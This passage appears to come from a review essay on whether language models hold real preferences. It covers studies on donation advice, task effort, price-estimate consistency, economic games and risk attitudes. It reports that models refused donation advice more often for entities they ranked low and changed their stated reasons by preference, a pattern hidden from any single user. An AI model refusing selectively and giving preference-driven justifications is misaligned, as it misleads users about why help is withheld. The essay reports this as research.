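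The models improved when asked to, so the result can't be explained by saying that effort has no downside for them and they were already doing their best. It could be explained if effort does have a downside, though it isn't clear what that would be for a language model. People may be similar. A professional translator might not translate a passage much better to save 1,000 lives than to save one, and few of us would conclude that she doesn't care about lives. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 51.2%.

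An experiment with real donations could distinguish between the three explanations. A researcher would tell the model truthfully that its actions decide where some money goes, and show it receipts from earlier rounds. In one part, the model would choose between two causes, with a neutral option available and the question worded in several ways. In another, it would check pages of text for errors and could stop at any time. Each page it checked would earn a fixed sum for one named cause. The researcher would then repeat the page-checking with imaginary money.

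| Explanation | Choice between real donations | Pages checked for real donations | Pages checked for imaginary donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utilities are an artefact of the questionnaire | Doesn't follow the fitted ranking | Same for all causes | Same for all causes |
| The preferences are real but don't motivate | Follows the fitted ranking | Same for all causes | Same for all causes |
| Imaginary gifts are no incentive | Follows the fitted ranking | More for high-ranked causes | Same for all causes |

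If effort is measured by the number of pages checked, the model chooses how much effort to make, which is harder to establish when effort is measured by the quality of an essay. But the task would have to allow stopping early, because a model trained to be helpful might otherwise check every page, whichever cause it was working for.

Even a real preference can predict a particular action poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that in people too, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly, and that asking people whether they intend to do a specific thing predicts it substantially better. Researchers could ask the models whether they intend to write better to help the pandas, as well as whether they prefer to save them.

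### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) found a much closer link between preferences and behaviour when the behaviour was giving advice. The researchers, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked each of five unnamed frontier models which it preferred in every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, and turned the answers into a ranking. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model, so they agreed much better than the different methods of measuring people's attitudes to risk did.

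In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their own rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations between ranking and suggested amount were 0.80 to 0.91.

The models often declined to advise, and did so more often for entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The stated reasons of three models also varied with their preferences. These models described the decision as a personal one in 96–99% of refusals about their most preferred entities, but in only 51–61% of refusals about their least preferred, where they more often said that they had to stay neutral. A user who saw only one refusal could not notice this pattern.

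The results were much weaker when the models had to do a task. In one test, the user was in a competition in which correct answers to yes-or-no reading questions would earn money for a named entity. Two of the five models were more accurate for entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. A correlation measures how regular a pattern is, not how large the effect is, and the model with the stronger correlation answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. Two other models showed no significant relationship. The fifth tended to do worse for entities it preferred, though this result met the researchers' threshold on only one of two sets of questions.

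Slama and colleagues also gave the models harder tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking challenges, and found no significant effects. They used only ten entities per model in these tests and warn that they could have missed small effects.

The results for advice and accuracy might differ simply because asking for advice is so similar to asking for a preference. A model can use the same evaluation of each name to answer both "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?". The prompt for the paired advice questions also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The agreement between preferences and advice could therefore still come from a score based on how pleasant the names sound, though a user who follows the advice will donate to the same place either way.

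Accuracy also has less room to change. Training rewards models for correct answers regardless of who benefits, and a reading question has only one correct answer. Ackerman reports in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* that even a strongly worded request for effort didn't improve scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, which is why he and Zhou used writing tasks.

Slama and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect their work, or the preferences may be shallow associations that influence a ranking but little else. Comparing versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training could help decide between these explanations. If the training suppresses the preferences, they should affect accuracy more in versions with less of that training.

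### Two ways of asking for a price

Many systems ask a language model to estimate what a user wants and then use the answers to choose a product. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single utility function could reproduce such answers. The models judged what a user with stated preferences would pay, so the results don't measure the models' own preferences.

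Ford and colleagues asked two kinds of question. In an item query, they asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. In an offer-pair query, they named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two offers. They connected the two kinds of query by assuming that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price.

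The cross-format test compares two methods of estimating the same preference. Suppose a model predicts that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and both cost $350. The second offer is then better by $60. If the model also predicts that the second flight's price could rise by only $25 before the user became indifferent, the two methods disagree by $35.

The path test uses only offer-pair queries. If the second flight is better than the third by $15, and the third is better than the first by $45, a direct comparison should put the second ahead of the first by $60. Each query went to the model in a new conversation, so it couldn't see its earlier answers and match them.

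The researchers put 300 queries to each of six models, 15 times each. They then found the utilities that fitted each model's average answers best, allowing every item to have any value. The table gives the average size of the remaining errors, in dollars and as a percentage of typical prices, and the results of the cross-format test:

| Model | Flights | Apartments (per month) | Hotels | Clear disagreements between formats | Clear reversals |
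|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
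| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

A clear reversal means that the first offer ranked higher in one format and the second ranked higher in the other, by more than chance variation would explain. Clear reversals were uncommon, so the formats differed far more often in the size of a preference than they clearly differed in its direction.

The errors for flights and apartments look small, but fitting a compromise hides some of the disagreement. In the two-flight example, the best compromise spreads the $35 evenly over the three answers, so the reported error would be only about $12. Qwen's results also need care. It has the largest error for hotels but the fewest clear disagreements, presumably because its answers varied so much that fewer differences stood out from the noise.

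Clear disagreements on the path test ranged from 6 of 96 for Qwen to 66 of 96 for Claude Opus 4.8, and clear reversals were rare. On four extra paths, the average error was larger with 8 or 16 small steps than with two. A system that adds up many small comparisons can therefore reach a noticeably different answer from the one it would get by asking directly.

Despite these failures, the models may still have consistent preferences of their own, just as a person can have steady tastes and guess badly about a stranger's. People's stated prices also change with the wording of the question. Ford and colleagues did not give their queries to people, so we can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

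### Choice tests and strategic games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared what three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) choose in standard economic tests with what they do in games. The fifteen tests were one-off choices, such as splitting money with someone else or paying to help the environment.

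In each game, the model played up to five rounds with a scripted partner, and the prompt explained the partner's rule. This removes much of the usual uncertainty about what a player believes. The three games were:

- **Public goods game:** tokens that a player contributes increase the players' total earnings but reduce the contributor's own.
- **Collective-risk dilemma:** both players may lose money if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
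- **Common-pool resource dilemma:** both players draw on a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

Abels and colleagues describe preferences in both settings with the same formula. If X is the player's own money, Y the partner's money and E the environmental outcome, utility is proportional to

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money, q is the dislike of inequality and v is the weight on the environment. Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to each player, so contributing it costs the player 0.4 and gives the partner 0.6. Without the inequality and environment terms, the player should contribute every token if a is above 0.4 and none if it is below.

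When the models had no instructions about what to value, the one-off tests put a at about a half, so the models seemed to care equally about both players' money. In every game, the estimates of a were close to zero. The tests also gave higher weights to the environment than the games did. Inequality seemed to matter little in both the tests and the games.

Abels and colleagues used preferences from the one-off tests to predict the models' choices in the final round of each game, where nobody has to plan ahead. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than its test answers implied. The models may have treated the games as contests to win, or their training text may contain many approved answers to questions about sharing money.

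The researchers also had to allow for mistakes when estimating these preferences, because a small contribution could mean that a model's preferences give little weight to its partner, that it looks only one round ahead, or that it gives too little weight to later rounds. They therefore estimated the preferences together with features of the decision process, including short-sightedness, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional random choices. The combined statistical model predicted held-out choices better than one that assumed perfect planning.

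This improves on treating every choice as the best one for the player, but it doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. Apart from the effect of habit, the decision rule always makes an action with a higher estimated value at least as likely as one with a lower value, so it excludes from the start a player who wants to lose but is bad at losing. The method also initially assumes that large departures from good planning are unlikely, and revises this only if the choices require it.

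Abels and colleagues found that a model fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. But they carried over the features of the decision process along with the preferences, so part of the success could come from a habit that appears in every game, such as repeating the previous action.

The researchers also used 24 profiles to tell the models what to value, so they knew roughly what the method should estimate. The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tests. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimate of v should have been 1. It was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Either the models didn't follow the instruction in that game or the method estimated their preferences wrongly. Running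 the same analysis on simulated players with known preferences would show how much of the error comes from the method.

### Risk preferences and retraining

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and different amounts of risk. They score an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ as

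V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. In one example, option A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The two scores are 0.05 − 0.0125β and 0.12 − 0.0544β, so a chooser with β below about 1.67 takes B and a more cautious one takes A. All twelve models were risk-averse, but by different amounts, so the same list of investments can lead to different portfolios depending on which company's model a client uses.

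A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise, in which the scores are the utilities. They read these utilities directly when a model's scores are available, instead of estimating them from repeated choices. Their proof applies to any network that picks tokens this way, including one that always answers "A", so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster test separately whether the scores behave as preferences should.

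The models almost always favoured an investment with a higher return and less risk, and their choices between pairs were almost perfectly transitive. They did worse when the researchers changed something that should have been irrelevant. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than both others could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the sizes of the gaps between them varied.

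The prompt in this task states the risks, so the researchers don't have to guess what the model believes about them. If a prompt left the probabilities open, they would need to measure those beliefs too. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then estimate the costs that would best explain the decision given those probabilities. This deals with part of the problem that Romeo's choice raised, provided the model uses the probabilities it states.

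Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open-weight model to have particular values of β, and its choices matched these targets closely. So training can give a model a chosen attitude to risk, at least when it picks investments. But this doesn't show what produced the model's choices before the training, and neither does Mazeika and colleagues' retraining on the answers of citizens' panels. The evidence would be more convincing if a model retrained only on investments also became more careful elsewhere, for instance about deleting files that have no backup.

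Changing a network's activity while it answers would test causation more directly. While a model reads "You receive a kayak", a researcher could shift its activity in the direction that one of Mazeika and colleagues' probes associates with higher utility. If the activity represents utility, the model should then choose the kayak over more of the alternatives, by about as much as the shift implies, and its answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. Slama and colleagues suggest using such shifts, called steering vectors, to test whether preferences cause the behaviour they correlate with. This method could also show whether the same activity affects donation advice, refusals and essay quality.

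### How the evidence scores on the five tests

The scores below are for utilities and preference rankings that researchers fitted to models' own choices. They leave out the prices that models estimated for other people.

| Test | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Pass | The choices could have contained many cycles, but capable models' choices contain few |
| Wording | Mixed | The order of outcomes is often stable, but the strength of a preference changes with position and extra options, and a neutral answer can remove it |
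| Agreement | Mixed | Paired and direct rankings agree closely, while one-off tests and games disagree about how much models care about others |
| Prediction | Mixed | Rankings predict donation advice and refusals, but not the quality of writing, and they predict accuracy only slightly and in some models |
| Cause | Not yet passed | Retraining can change a model's choices, but this doesn't identify what caused them originally |

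Refutation is the easiest test to pass, since a model that always picked the more pleasant description would also pass it. The mixed score on prediction depends on how much weight is given to donation advice. This advice matters to users, but it is so close to the original question that it provides less support than a link with essay quality would have. The studies also used different models and outcomes, so no single fitted function has received all of these scores. Running all five tests on one model and one set of outcomes would show whether the passes and failures occur together.
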